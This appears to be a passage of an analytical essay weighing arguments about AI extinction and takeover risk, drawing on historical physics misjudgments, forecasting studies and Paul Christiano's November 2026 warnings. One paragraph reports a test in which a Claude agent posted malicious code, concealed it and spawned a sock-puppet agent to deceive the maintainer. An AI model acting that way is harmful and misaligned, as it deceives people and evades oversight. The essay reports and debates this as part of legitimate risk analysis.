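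Rutherford and Millikan both reasoned from matter as it occurs in nature and overlooked what people could make from it. A similar mistake is possible with AI. For instance, the good behaviour of today's models may be weak evidence of how a system trained differently and given far more power would behave.

The calculation about the atmosphere is a better model for a risk skeptic, because it compares two quantities that other physicists can check. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Even a careful calculation can leave something out. In 1954 Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. The yield was two and a half times the estimate, a larger factor than the 1.6 safety margin in the atmosphere calculation, though that calculation's exaggerated assumptions provided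 extra safety.

Every dismissal of human extinction has been correct so far, but this gives AI risk skeptics little support, because nobody would have survived to record a wrong one.

### The ten percent argument

Rabi told Fermi in 1939 that ten percent is not a remote possibility if people may die of it. On this view, showing that a catastrophe's probability isn't tiny is enough to justify precautions, even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

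Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the conversation in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that an expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change, and they ask what physical argument Fermi had for answering "Nuts!" and whether the idea just felt crazy to him. They reject the moral that every remote possibility is worth worrying about if it could kill everyone. They don't consider ten percent remote, and they think a sufficiently remote danger would not be worth thinking about.

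Yudkowsky and Soares's account is a little unfair to Fermi. It goes from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's estimate of ten percent without mentioning the discovery of fission in between. By the time Fermi spoke, the main uncertainty was how many neutrons fission released, which nobody had measured. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject defences of Fermi partly because he turned out to be wrong, but one result can't discredit an estimate of ten percent.

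A critic can reply that if Rabi's argument works for any probability, however small, it would justify stopping almost any project. About eight billion people are alive, so a 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance still amounts to 8,000. In 1922 the same reasoning would have supported the newspaper that Aston mocked. It can also support opposite policies, because someone else can claim a one-in-a-million chance that delaying AI will leave people defenceless against a pandemic that kills everyone.

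Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by allowing that some dangers are too remote to matter, but they then need evidence that the danger from AI isn't too remote. The size of the disaster isn't evidence of that. In one disputed account, Compton would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. With some 2.3 billion people alive then, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

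The physicists could find evidence fairly easily. Szilard and Zinn detected neutrons from fission in an afternoon, which made the ten percent estimate for a chain reaction look too low, and calculations suggested that the danger of igniting the atmosphere was negligible. Tests can show how AI models behave now, but no comparable experiment can safely show whether a far more capable model would take control.

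### Whether better forecasters worry more

If the forecasters who predicted near-term events best also gave the highest estimates of extinction risk, that would be some indirect evidence against risk skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in its 2022 tournament, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

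This is weak evidence that participants' accuracy is unrelated to their fears. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers by then, and they covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the result doesn't measure accuracy about AI alone. The most and least accurate groups also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill to compare with participants' fears.

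On the AI results alone, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, and they also tend to worry more about AI. In a separate project with 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a concerned group, all specialists, and a skeptical group, mainly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

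Underestimating AI progress can explain only part of that gap. In the 2026 survey, respondents considered a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the skeptics raised their estimate fivefold, it would be 0.6 percent, about a thirtieth of the other group's. Most of the disagreement must be about what capable AI would do and whether people could control it.

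Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025 shows that people worried about AI can predict its progress well. Three quarters of the 421 participants gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and the group's median forecasts of test scores were mostly close. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between participants who expected such AI sooner and those who expected it later, but it did not compare participants by how worried they were.

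Even this worried group underestimated one danger. OpenAI had rated its models' potential to help with biological, chemical and similar weapons as medium. The group gave a 30 percent chance that the rating would rise to high, and it did. Many of them had doubted that a model could usefully help people with little training.

### The warnings of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and people would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

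In a podcast a week later, Christiano said that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He admitted that few people shared his view that the labs should stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better.

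His evidence covers more than the first premise. For capability, he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. For unintended goals, he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. In the test, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It then hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. On control, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

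Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison makes the worry about controlling AI plausible, but people design and train AI systems, whereas no animal has designed and trained a more intelligent animal.

Christiano's two numbers imply roughly a 30 percent chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year. This is only approximate, because the numbers rest on somewhat different assumptions about whether the labs slow down. Two kinds of skeptic could reduce his 10 percent to 1:

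| | Superintelligence within a year | Takeover if it arrives | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, roughly | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| A capability skeptic | 3% | 30% | 1% |
| A risk skeptic | 33% | 3% | 1% |

The famous mistaken dismissals give reason to question the capability skeptic's 3 percent, but they are irrelevant to the risk skeptic's 3 percent. Christiano's and Hinton's own records don't help much either, since Christiano had been too doubtful about the Mathematical Olympiad and Hinton too confident about AI replacing radiologists.

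A debate later that month contained both kinds of disagreement. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. Past dismissals are relevant to the disagreement about dates but not to the one about how AI would treat people, because earlier technologies such as aeroplanes and reactors did not make decisions of that kind.

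Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for risk skepticism because they explain how people would stay in control. They argue that companies will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable on smaller ones, so a system with the wrong goals should fail early. The GitHub incident partly supports them, since it was discovered in a test. But a capable system might behave well until it had more power, and a company that feared losing to a rival might not wait for enough tests.

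History does offer evidence about how people act under competition. Bohr, on the atomic bomb, and Woolley, on the Moon landing, both underestimated what governments would spend to beat an enemy or a rival. But physicists who feared a German bomb still stopped to check whether their own would ignite the atmosphere. That check required only calculations, whereas Christiano thinks the labs may need six to twelve months just to fix their security.
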